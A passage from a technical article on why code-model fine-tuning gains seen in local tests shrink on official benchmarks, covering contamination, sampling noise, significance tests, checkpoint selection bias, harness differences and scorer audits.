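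Greater use of code seems to explain only part of the gain. At those two accuracies, a model that uses code in 65% of its answers would score 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches the starting score. Using code in every answer would raise the score to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The coin-flip reward raised it by 21.4 points, so accuracy must also have improved among answers with code, answers without code, or both.

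Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2% on a newer benchmark, so it wasn't just unusually good at guessing how problems end.

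Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have seen before. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that on MATH-500 the random and incorrect rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

The memorisation is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't prove that it caused the gains. Long sums with awkward fractions differ from MATH-500 problems in many ways, and writing Python without running it may not help much with such sums. AIME, a mathematics competition with new problems every year, allows a fairer comparison. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models'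 training data ended, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This fits the contamination account, though each year has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

The chat template is a more mundane possible explanation. Wu and colleagues found that the official template made the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, much worse. After training, the model scored about as well as the untrained model did with no template. The version that had already learned the template gained very little from the same training. A large part of the gain may therefore have been a recovery of accuracy lost because the evaluation used the template.

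All of these explanations may be partly right. In each, the official score rises by 20 points even though the reward taught the model nothing about which answers are correct. A developer who sees such a rise after training on a local test suite can't assume that the tests caused it.

Both experiments measured performance on mathematics, so they don't show how large the effect is for code. But many code experiments also start from Qwen2.5 models, including Ye and colleagues' comparison of test suites for contest problems. Their two base models gained about 12 points from training with the weaker tests, and some of that gain might have appeared with almost any reward. The difference of one or two points between the weaker and better tests is less doubtful, because both versions started from the same model and an effect common to all rewards would have raised both scores.

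## Sampling noise and the choice of checkpoint

Several studies described so far report gains of one or two points, which chance alone can produce on most code benchmarks. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the ones its makers might have written, and pass@1 often comes from a single attempt at each task. A different sample of tasks, or a second attempt at the same ones, would give a somewhat different score even with the same model and a faultless harness.

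If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the typical size of the chance error in its score, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70% on HumanEval's 164 tasks this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 164) = 0.036, or 3.6 points. A comparison of two models contains two such errors. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, and a difference has to exceed 1.96 times that to be significant at the 5% level. (Two equally good models would differ by that much only one time in 20.) For two models that solve about 70% of the tasks, the figures in percentage points are:

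| Tasks | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (SWE-Marathon) | 10.2 | 14.5 | 28 |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 3.6 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 731 (SWE-Bench Pro, public) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

If fine-tuning produces a true improvement of three points on HumanEval-style tasks, comparing the model's average scores before and after would detect it only about 9% of the time. About one time in four, the fine-tuned model would score lower than the original.

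The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks come from only 11 repositories, and a model that handles one repository well may gain on dozens of tasks at once, so the estimate of 1.7 points is probably too low. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for grouped tasks, called clustered standard errors.

### Comparing two models task by task

Comparing only the models' average scores ignores information, because both models attempted the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes.

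McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the models disagree. Call a task gained if only the fine-tuned model solves it, and lost if only the original does. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin flip. The p-value is the chance that the flips would come out at least as lopsided as they did. For larger counts, a good approximation is

z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

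with the result significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In these four invented cases, the original model solves 115 of HumanEval's 164 tasks.

| Gained | Lost | Change in score | p-value from averages | p-value from McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | +3.0 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 15 | +3.0 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 2 | +6.1 | 0.21 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 20 | +6.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

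The paired test helps a lot only when the models rarely disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. For a model scoring 70% on HumanEval, that means about 34 disagreements, close to the case with 20 gains and 15 losses. A model and its fine-tuned copy may disagree less often, but not always. The ten fine-tuned Gemma models in Yu and colleagues' experiment each gained about 13 HumanEval tasks on average and lost between 8 and 9. For any one of these models, a net gain of that size could easily be chance.

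### Noise from tasks, answers and training runs

Pairing often helps so little because the same model doesn't solve the same tasks every time. Suppose a model always solves half of HumanEval and solves each of the other tasks 40% of the time. It averages 70%, and p(1 − p) = 0.21 splits into 0.09 from differences in difficulty between tasks and 0.12 from the randomness of its answers. Pairing removes the part that comes from difficulty, and averaging several attempts per task shrinks the part that comes from answers. If two models both behave like this, the standard error of the difference between them is:

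| | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing averages | 5.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Comparing task by task | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |

With both remedies, a three-point gain becomes detectable, although in practice a little task noise remains after pairing because fine-tuning helps more on some tasks than on others. Wang reports similar figures for HumanEval, where the smallest detectable difference is 11 points when comparing averages and 2 to 4 points when pairing tasks and averaging attempts. In a comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z from 1.7 to 3.5. Many developers already have such results because they test checkpoints throughout training.

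Coding agents have a lot of answer noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified with two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each configuration ten times. The highest and lowest scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs still varied at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable token, because small rounding differences in the computation can change which token that is. In one case, two runs on the same task had the same first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

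They calculate that a developer needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain, and 36 runs for a one-point gain. Those runs would establish a gain only on these 500 tasks, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

Training is a third source of noise. A random seed sets the order of the training examples and the answers sampled in reinforcement learning, so the same recipe gives a different model with each seed. A seed can make a model better or worse on many tasks at once, so testing on more tasks or with more attempts will not average out its effect.

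| Source of noise | More attempts per task | Pairing by task | More tasks | More training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Sampled answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training seed | No | No | No | Yes |

Estimates of seed noise for code vary widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning with three seeds and found standard deviations on LiveCodeBench of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) generated new synthetic data for each of four repeats and found 0.3 to 1.5 points, much smaller than the gain from 23% to 48%. But in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the code score over three seeds was 1.7 points for one agent and 6.9 for another. Estimates from three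 runs are very rough, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be half to six times the measured one.

A bad seed can also look like a formatting problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used the same recipe three times to train a model to reason in Greek, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the weakest run, 41% of the replies lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The gap between seeds was larger than the effect of any recipe change the paper tested.

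Developers need repeated training runs to claim that a method produces better models, but not to find out whether one saved model beats the original. If a 7-billion-parameter model's score has a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4. The better tests in Ye and colleagues' experiment added 0.8 to 1.8 points. All four models improved, which would happen one time in 16 if the better tests made no difference.

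### Decoding settings, software and hardware

The usual error bars also leave out variation from the evaluation settings. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured this variation in nine mathematics models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, changing the sampling seed could move one model's score by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, which restricts sampling to the more probable tokens, by up to 8. Running the same test on different computers moved AIME scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Switching between two evaluation programs left one model's score at 26.6% but changed another's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

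They then retested published models under one fixed setup, with ten seeds on the smallest benchmarks. Most of the models trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B showed no significant improvement over it, including the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15%. DeepScaleR was an exception, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024, up from 28.7%, and 30.3% on AIME 2025, up from 22.3%.

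STILL-3, one of the models without a significant improvement, averaged six points more than the original model on AIME 2024. With ten runs each, the standard error from sampling answers is only about 2.3 points, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the lead. But the lead shrank to 1.7 points on the 2025 problems. The 2024 problems may have suited the model, or some of their answers may have leaked, and running more seeds would not have revealed either.

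Evaluation settings matter for code too. DeepSWE-preview, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B. In the harness used for its training, Bjarnason and colleagues measured 34.4% for it and 23.9% for Qwen3-32B at the temperatures the models' developers recommend. At a temperature of 0, DeepSWE-preview scored 19.2% and Qwen3-32B scored 22.3%. The fine-tuned model went from 10.5 points ahead to 3.1 points behind, a change far larger than noise between runs can explain. This result illustrates why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance.

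Hardware can matter even more for agents, which have to compile and run programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a six-point difference in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

### Why the chosen checkpoint falls back

A training run saves many checkpoints, and developers often keep the one with the best proxy score. *PragReST* (2026), a project on language understanding, saved one after every GRPO step and chose the one that scored highest on fresh examples under the training reward. A checkpoint chosen this way tends to be good, but sampling noise also tends to inflate its score, an effect called the winner's curse. The inflation doesn't carry over to the official benchmark.

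Suppose a developer has 16 checkpoints and tests each with one attempt at the same 164 proxy tasks, which are like the ones in the earlier example. Because the tasks are the same, most of the chance differences between checkpoints come from randomness in their answers, which gives each score a standard error of 2.7 points. The best of 16 normally distributed scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if every checkpoint's true score is 70%, the best will appear to score about 74.8%. The official score will then show no gain, and the developer may mistake the 4.8-point difference for a real loss and look for its cause.

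Real checkpoints differ in their true scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, the checkpoint with the highest proxy score will appear 5.1 points better than the average checkpoint but actually be 0.6 points better. With a proxy of 1,000 tasks, it will appear 2.6 points better and actually be 1.2 points better. A larger proxy therefore leads to a better choice of checkpoint and a less inflated score.

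*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. This changes the models' prompts, not their weights, but the selection works the same way. The final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection examples than on held-out examples when there were 16 selection examples, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. Testing the first and last versions on 64 examples never used for selection removed the bias on average, although a single estimate of the gain was still off by about six points.

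Selecting a checkpoint may not help much. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 60 training runs on mathematics. Checkpoints in a typical run differed by a few points, but choosing the one with the best accuracy on about 310 validation examples beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points. Choosing by validation loss (how improbable the reference answers are under the model) was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last.

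In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, by contrast, the checkpoint with the best proxy score from one agent's runs beat the final checkpoint in all five subjects, including code (71.9% versus 70.5%). The final checkpoints had fallen well below the original model in mathematics. Selection probably helps most when training can damage a model, because the real differences between checkpoints are then large.

The winner's curse inflates whichever score the developer uses to select a checkpoint. The official score therefore remains a fair estimate if the developer selects on the proxy, but it is inflated if they try every checkpoint on the official benchmark and report the best. Matton and colleagues call choosing models by their HumanEval score "akin to p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same bias across leaderboards, where the top score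 tends to overstate the winning model's ability.

The bias reverses when a selected checkpoint becomes the baseline for another round of training. Its lucky score on the selection tasks makes the next gain look too small. In *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, Chen and Li (2026) use this reversed bias to guard against approving worthless updates, though it could also hide a small real gain. They run a one-sided McNemar test with the baseline's old scores, and reusing those scores can double the number of paired tasks for the same amount of evaluation.

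### One benchmark, two baselines

The baseline score is noisy too, even when nobody selected it. On the 113 tasks of the DeepSWE benchmark, the public score for Kimi K2.7 Code was 31.0%, or 35 tasks. Mehta and colleagues ran the same model in the same harness and got 26.5%, or 30 tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, a gap of five tasks is about one standard error, so chance alone could explain it. Their trained model solved 49 tasks, a gain of 12.4 points over the public baseline (p = 0.055) and 16.8 points over their own (p = 0.008). Both baselines are reasonable, but the gain is significant at the 5% level only against their own.

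Two of their other gains were also just short of significance. The model went from 439 to 474 of 731 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro (p = 0.059) and from 1 to 5 of 20 on SWE-Marathon (p = 0.089). These p-values come from a test that compares totals. Under McNemar's test, which compares results task by task, the SWE-Bench Pro gain would be significant if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 320 tasks, which is very likely for two versions of one model. The SWE-Marathon gain would still not be significant, because even if the trained model lost no tasks, the p-value would be 0.125.

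Combining benchmarks helps in such cases because it adds tasks. Mehta and colleagues pooled their five independent task sets and estimated an average gain of 7.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.0. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than most of the individual results.

### What an inconclusive result can support

The 95% interval for the SWE-Bench Pro gain runs from −0.2 to 9.7 points. The gain is not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the training failed to transfer, since most of the interval is positive. An inconclusive result supports a claim of no transfer only if the interval's upper limit is too low to matter.

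To make such a claim, the developer has to decide how large a difference would matter, preferably before seeing the scores. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that the developer would accept. If the data rule out a loss that large, the developer can report that the new model is not meaningfully worse. Zhang used a margin of 1.5 points to compare the two sets of training tests. Another margin can define the smallest gain worth having.

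Suppose a model's proxy score rises by 10 points and its official score rises by 0.5, with a standard error of 1.0 on the official gain. The developer has set a margin of 2 points for both losses and gains. The one-sided 95% limits on the official change are 0.5 − 1.645 = −1.1 and 0.5 + 1.645 = 2.1. The developer can report that fine-tuning didn't lower the official score by two points or more, but can't quite rule out a gain of two points. If the proxy gain is accurate, the upper limit also puts transfer at no more than about a fifth of that gain, which is more informative than saying the official gain wasn't significant.

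Ruling out small gains takes a lot of data. If two equally good models disagree on 10% of tasks, a developer needs about 1,500 tasks with one attempt each for an 80% chance of ruling out a two-point gain. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the developer would need to use repeated attempts, add more benchmarks or settle for ruling out larger gains. Chang and colleagues had enough runs to estimate the benefit of choosing a checkpoint by accuracy with a narrow 95% interval, from −0.33 to +0.35 points. They call the benefit unresolved because the interval includes zero. But the interval excludes gains of half a point or more, which is enough for a developer with similar training runs to decide against selection if a smaller gain wouldn't be worth the effort.

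## Comparing local and official scores to find the cause

A local run and an official run usually differ in their tasks, tests, prompt wrapper and harness, so a developer can't tell from the two scores alone which difference removed the gain. To find out, the developer can move from one setup to the other by changing one thing at a time, and score both the original model and the fine-tuned one after each change.

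### Five measurements

A model might gain 20 points on its training tasks and 1 point on the official benchmark. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Setup | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Gain | Gain lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, local tests | 50 | 70 | 20 | – |
| Training tasks, stricter tests | 43 | 59 | 16 | 4 |
| New tasks from the same source, stricter tests | 42 | 55 | 13 | 3 |
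| Official tasks, training wrapper | 27 | 35 | 8 | 5 |
| Official tasks, official harness | 27 | 28 | 1 | 7 |

If g₁ to g₅ are the five gains, then

g₁ − g₅ = (g₁ − g₂) + (g₂ − g₃) + (g₃ − g₄) + (g₄ − g₅)

because every gain in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The four losses therefore always add up to the whole gap, here 4 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 19 points.

The original model's scores matter as much as the fine-tuned model's. When the developer switches to the official tasks, the fine-tuned model's score drops by 20 points, but the original model's also drops by 15 because the official tasks are harder for both. The gain from fine-tuning has therefore shrunk by only 5 points.

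The second measurement needs no new replies from either model, since the developer can run the stricter tests on saved programs. Running both sets of tests is better than running only the stricter ones, because some programs pass the stricter tests but fail the local ones, as Zhang found on MBPP.

The last step changes several things at once, including the instructions, the extractor, the tools and the limit on reply length. If much of the gain disappears at this step, the developer can split it further. Running the official extractor on the replies saved from the fourth measurement takes little compute and isolates the effect of the extractor.

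The compute needed for each measurement depends mostly on the kind of task. For short functions, two models making ten attempts at each of 164 tasks produce 3,280 replies, which takes little compute. For agents, one attempt by each model at the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks requires 1,462 runs in a full repository. A developer might use a random 100 tasks for the intermediate measurements, but each score would then have a standard error of up to 5 points.

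### The order of the changes

The order of the steps can change each step's share of the gap, but not the total. Suppose the official harness reads every reply from the original model in the example but only four out of five from the fine-tuned one. On the official tasks, the fine-tuned model then loses a fifth of its 35 points, or 7. If the developer had switched harnesses first, while still using new tasks from the training source, the model would have lost a fifth of 55 points, or 11.

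| Order | Lost to the harness | Lost to the tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks first, then harness | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Harness first, then tasks | 11 | 1 | 12 |

Neither split is more correct. Averaging the two gives 9 points for the harness and 3 for the tasks (the Shapley value). With four changes there are 24 possible orders, and some require combinations that don't exist, such as official tasks with the developer's local tests.

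The official end of the sequence shows what each repair would achieve, which is mostly what a developer wants to know. Making all the fine-tuned model's replies readable would raise the official gain from 1 point to 8. If better-matched training tasks instead raised the gain on official tasks in the training wrapper to 13 points, the same as on new tasks from the training source, the fine-tuned model would score 40 in that wrapper. The official harness would still lose a fifth of that, leaving a score of 32 and an official gain of 5 points. Doing both would raise the official gain to 13. Fixing the format therefore comes first, however the developer divides up the loss.

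### What to repair

| Where the gain disappears | Likely cause | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter tests on the training tasks | The reward pays for wrong programs | Strengthen or drop the weakest test suites |
| New tasks from the same source | The model has learned particular tasks | Use more tasks, with fewer passes over each |
| Official tasks in the training wrapper | The tasks differ in kind, or the official tests are faulty | Read the failures, then change the training tasks |
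| Official harness | Prompts, extraction, tools or limits differ | Train in several formats, including the official one |
| A repeat of the first measurement | The local gain was luck | Compare more runs before repairing anything |

In the hypothetical case, a developer who generated thousands more exercises because the official score stayed flat would be working on the wrong problem.

The task step is the hardest to interpret because it changes the tests along with the tasks. If the gain disappears at this step, the official tasks may differ in kind from the local ones, the official tests may reject correct programs, or the original model may have already memorised some answers and had less to gain. Running both models on a second, newer benchmark in the same wrapper helps separate these causes. If the gain reappears there, the problem is probably in the first benchmark.

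A gain can also grow at a step. Fine-tuning that only teaches a base model the official chat template produces a much larger gain in the official run than in a run whose prompt format suits the base model better. Learning the template may explain much of the improvement in the experiments by Rank and colleagues. If a gain fell by 7 points at an earlier step and rose by 7 at the last, the local and official gains would match, and a developer who compared only those two would see nothing to investigate.

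Finally, the loss measured at each step is noisy. Suppose the official benchmark in the example has 164 tasks and the local set of new tasks has 500. Even if the developer compares the models task by task, the standard errors of the two gains are roughly 3.6 and 2.2 points, so the standard error of their difference is about 4.2 points. The 5-point loss at the task step could easily be chance. The harness step is more reliable because the tasks stay the same.

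### Reproducing the original model's score

Before comparing any gains, a developer should run the original model in the official harness and try to match its published score. If the result is far off, something in the setup differs from the published run, and the difference will affect every later comparison. Mavrin's search for gpt-oss's missing tools began with scores that nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce. The check takes one benchmark run, or a few if the first gap is small enough to be chance.

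Scores in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) show how much the baseline can matter. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 2 by training Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, first on a large amount of code and then with reinforcement learning in the editor's own harness. It scored both models on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, an internal benchmark of tasks from its engineers' coding sessions.

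| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness | Gain over each baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 | +25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | +14.4 or +10.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | +8.6 or +0.7 |

The training added either 8.6 points or practically nothing on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of bug fixes in several programming languages. Cursor takes the cautious reading and describes the two models' performance there as similar.

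The 8.6 points come from a comparison in a single harness, which is normally the better kind. But Composer 2 had trained in that harness and Kimi K2.5 hadn't, so part of the gain may come from learning Cursor's tools. Running Composer 2 in Moonshot's harness would test this. A score near 82% would mean that the whole gain carries over to another harness, while a score near 73% would mean that the training had mostly removed a disadvantage the model had in Cursor's harness. That run would be the fifth measurement in the sequence, but it is missing because all of Composer 2's public scores are for official tasks in the training harness.

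Cursor's harness doesn't put every model at a disadvantage. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the four models with scores from both Cursor and their developers did 2.0 to 7.9 points worse there than their developers had reported, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-5 did 3.4 points better.

A harness that reproduces the original model's score may still give the wrong score for the fine-tuned model. In the invented example, the original model scores 27 in both wrappers, so a developer who checked only that model would wrongly conclude that the harness was fine.

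### Running two scorers on the same programs

The developer can also check the scorers without running a model. The simplest way is to run a few hundred saved programs through both the local and official scorers and read every case where the verdicts differ. Because the programs are the same, any disagreement comes from the tests, the time limits or the software that runs the programs.

Several teams that write tests for contest problems have checked those tests against programs already known to be correct or incorrect. *CodeContests+* (2025) sampled 100 accepted and 100 rejected human submissions per problem where possible, which gave 10,166 problems with at least ten of each. It reports the share of correct programs that the tests accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject. *AetherCode* (2025) requires 100% on both measures, but only for the solutions it collected, and a newly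 trained model may make mistakes that don't appear in any of them.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Precision depends partly on which model wrote the programs. If a test suite accepts 98% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, its precision is 91% when half of a model's programs are correct, but 52% when only a tenth are. A suite with high precision on a strong model's programs could therefore be unreliable for a weak model on hard tasks.

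The two error rates also show what a faulty scorer does to a gain. If a is the share of correct programs accepted, b the share of wrong programs accepted, and q the true share of correct programs, then

measured score = aq + b(1 − q)

measured gain = (a − b) × true gain

With the rates above, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8.8 points. Fixed error rates make a weak model's score too high but its gain slightly too small. They can't produce a gain when there is no true gain. For that to happen, b has to rise during training, which it does if the fine-tuned model's wrong programs are more often of a kind that the tests accept. So a developer who has checked the scorer on human submissions, or on the original model's programs, should repeat the check on the fine-tuned model's programs.

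Local and official scores often disagree because of differences in compilers or scoring methods. *CodeHacker* (2026) copied the Windows compiler setup of the contest site Codeforces so that its verdicts would match the site's. The compiler can matter because C++'s `long` type usually holds 32 bits on Windows and 64 on Linux, so a program can work on a developer's Linux machine and overflow on the official Windows judge. The paper also evaluated ordinary problems separately from those that need a special judge, a program that decides whether an output is valid. If a problem asks for any two numbers that add up to 10, "3 7" and "4 6" are both right, but a scorer that compares text with a stored answer will reject at least one of them. Special judges can also be faulty, and *CodeHacker* uses its own corrected versions because the original ones sometimes gave false verdicts.

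Checking a suite's line coverage takes less work. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) has an optional filter that traces which lines of the reference solution the tests execute and excludes bugs on lines that no test reaches. Like Zhang's audit before training, which samples programs, this check finds suites with obvious gaps. But it would miss the earlier bracket counter, since that function's whole body is a single return statement that any test would execute.

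### Asking an outside judge

If the official tests are secret, the developer can still submit programs and see the results. DeepMind's researchers did this with AlphaCode in 2021 because they knew that their own dataset's tests accepted some wrong programs and many slow ones, and couldn't properly handle problems with several valid answers. They entered the system in ten Codeforces contests, with at most ten submissions per problem, and it finished on average in the top 54.3% of participants.

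This was a better test of the system than any local score, but a contest rank can't explain a gap between local and official scores because it also depends on submission speed and the strength of the other entrants. The researchers had entered a combination of two models because it did best on their validation problems, but it turned out to be slightly worse than the larger model alone.

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, models repair bugs planted in working programs, and tests from existing datasets check the repairs. To find out how often those tests accept a wrong repair, the paper sampled 216 repairs, from nine models, that had passed the tests but differed from the reference solution. It submitted them to the official judge of LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems. The judge rejected 4, a false-positive rate of 1.85%.

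With only four rejections, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.7%. The result is still useful for finding out why a local gain is missing from the official score. If a model passes 70% of its tasks locally and 1.85% of those passes are wrong, false positives account for only 1.3 points of its score.

The rate is probably low because a repaired program is easier to check than one written from scratch. The model starts from code that is nearly right, so the tests only have to catch mistakes in what it changes. The four rejected repairs changed more of the program on average than the accepted ones, which fits this explanation. For programs that models write from scratch, the paper cites a false-positive rate of 6% to 7% on LiveCodeBench, from a sample of 101, so the lower rate isn't a safe estimate for a developer who trains on whole programs.

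The check couldn't detect correct programs that the local tests had rejected, because all 216 repairs had passed locally. It also covered only the part of the benchmark that comes from LiveCodeBench, although the paper gives 1.85% as the rate for its whole dataset. The rest comes from library-use and repository tasks, for which no public judge exists. LeetCode's hidden tests may themselves accept a few wrong programs.

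### Fixing the checkpoint and the rules in advance

Choosing the checkpoint before seeing any official score, as Mehta and colleagues did, takes no extra work and keeps selection from biasing the result. However, a developer who commits to the final checkpoint may get a bad one if the model got worse late in training. To avoid this, the developer can instead fix a rule in advance, such as taking the checkpoint with the best score on a large proxy set.

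The rules for counting failures need the same treatment. On Terminal-Bench 3, 8 of the trained model's 74 runs failed because of the harness. Mehta and colleagues left them out, which gives 8 solved tasks out of 66, or 12.1%. Counting them as failures would have lowered the score to 10.8% and the gain from 10.7 points to 9.4. They report both versions, and the conclusion is the same, though it might not be with a smaller gain. A developer who picks the rule after seeing the scores will be tempted to pick the one that makes the model look better. Leaving runs out also favours the model if the harness tends to crash on long, difficult tasks that the model would have failed anyway.

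Local and official evaluations can also differ in settings that are easy to overlook, such as whether the model reasons before answering. In the open project *Qwen3.5-4B KodCode RLVR*, a developer trains a small model with GRPO on 1,000 Python problems from KodCode. One run starts from a version of the model that answers directly, and the other from a version that reasons first. The developer plans to score each trained model on a local holdout and on EvalPlus, and to compare it with its starting version in the same mode. This is close to the pairing that the diagnostic sequence requires.

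The local evaluator sets the reasoning mode through the chat-template setting it sends with every request, while EvalPlus relies on the server's default. If the developer started the server with the wrong default, the model would answer directly in the local evaluation but reason at length in EvalPlus, with no error message. Under the project's instructions, the developer avoids this by setting the default explicitly and restarting the server between modes.

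The training rewards and the local evaluator also run programs in different environments. Training runs them in fresh remote sandboxes without network access, while the local evaluator runs them on the evaluation machine. A program that needs a library missing from one environment, or more time than the sandbox allows, could pass in one and fail in the other. Running the same saved programs in both would show whether this happens and take only a few minutes.

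The project page has instructions but no results, so it doesn't yet show whether the gains transfer. The project uses one seed per run, so a difference of a point or two would be hard to interpret. Its developer says "a negative or neutral delta is still useful" if the records explain it. This is sensible, because developers rarely publish flat results with enough detail for anyone to find the cause.

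### Reading failed outputs

Scores can show where a gain disappears, but a developer usually has to read outputs to learn why. The developer can first sort the failures into replies with no extractable program, programs that crash before any test, programs that give wrong answers, programs that time out, and correct programs that the tests reject. The first two groups suggest a problem in the harness, and the last suggests a problem in the benchmark. Reading 100 outputs at five minutes each takes about eight hours, but the first twenty are often enough to reveal a broken extractor.

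For agents, the share of tests that failed runs pass can help identify the cause. A model whose failed runs are mostly near-misses, like the original model's DeepSWE runs in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, probably misses an occasional requirement. If most failed runs pass no tests, a tool or format problem is a better guess. The share of tests passed is only a rough guide, though, because a single missed requirement can break many tests or none.

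The reader should see both models' outputs in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. Otherwise it's easy to find signs of progress in the fine-tuned model's work. The sample should also include tasks that only the original model solved, since these show what the training damaged.

False positives are incorrect repairs that pass the tests, so finding them requires checking the passes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that experienced Python programmers read 100 repairs that had passed and found no errors. By the rule of three, this puts the error rate among passing repairs below about 3%. People also miss bugs, so this is weaker evidence than if a good judge had found no errors.

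### Predicting a public score from an internal one

Even a good internal benchmark may not predict the official score, because its tasks can differ from the public ones. Cursor argues that public benchmarks are only loosely related to how useful a model is in practice. The tasks in CursorBench, its internal benchmark, come from its engineers and are larger and vaguer than public ones. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, and its description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. In one task, the agent gets a short bug report about a retry loop and has to work out from the code and the server logs that the build tool caused the fault.

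Cursor's own figures suggest a closer relationship, at least for ranking. Across the ten models it tested, CursorBench scores have a rank correlation of 0.87 with SWE-bench Multilingual scores and 0.88 with Terminal-Bench scores. Some of the Terminal-Bench scores come from other harnesses. The models range from 36% to 64% on CursorBench, and almost any two reasonable coding benchmarks would roughly agree over such a wide range.

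Agreement about ranks doesn't help much with the size of a gain. Composer 2 is 13 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on CursorBench and level with it on SWE-bench Multilingual. Cursor's successive models show the same problem:

| Change of model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 to 1.5 | +6.2 | +9.0 | +7.9 |
| Composer 1.5 to 2 | +17.1 | +7.8 | +13.8 |

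Each point gained on CursorBench came with a gain of about 1.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in the first change, but less than half a point in the second. Applying the first ratio to Composer 2 would have predicted a gain of about 25 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, three times the actual gain.

From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 in Cursor's harness, scores rose by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Ceilings explain some of this difference, since a higher starting score leaves less room to improve. The number of failed tasks fell by 40%, 27% and 25% respectively, figures that are much closer together. CursorBench, the internal benchmark, still improved the most. This is expected, because Cursor trained the model on tasks meant to resemble its users' work and tracked its CursorBench score during training, which makes CursorBench a proxy in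 the sense used here.

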